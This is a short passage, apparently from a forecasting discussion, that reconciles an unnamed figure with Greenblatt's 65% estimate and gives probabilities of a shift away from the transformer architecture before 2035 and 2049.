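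A forecaster could consistently accept both this figure and Greenblatt's 65%. This figure seems to reflect more scepticism about current methods, but Greenblatt's estimate covers only the years before 2035, and a later AGI leaves more time for something to replace the transformer. From the end of 2026, the working list gives a 42% chance of at least one shift before 2035 and a 74% chance before 2049.
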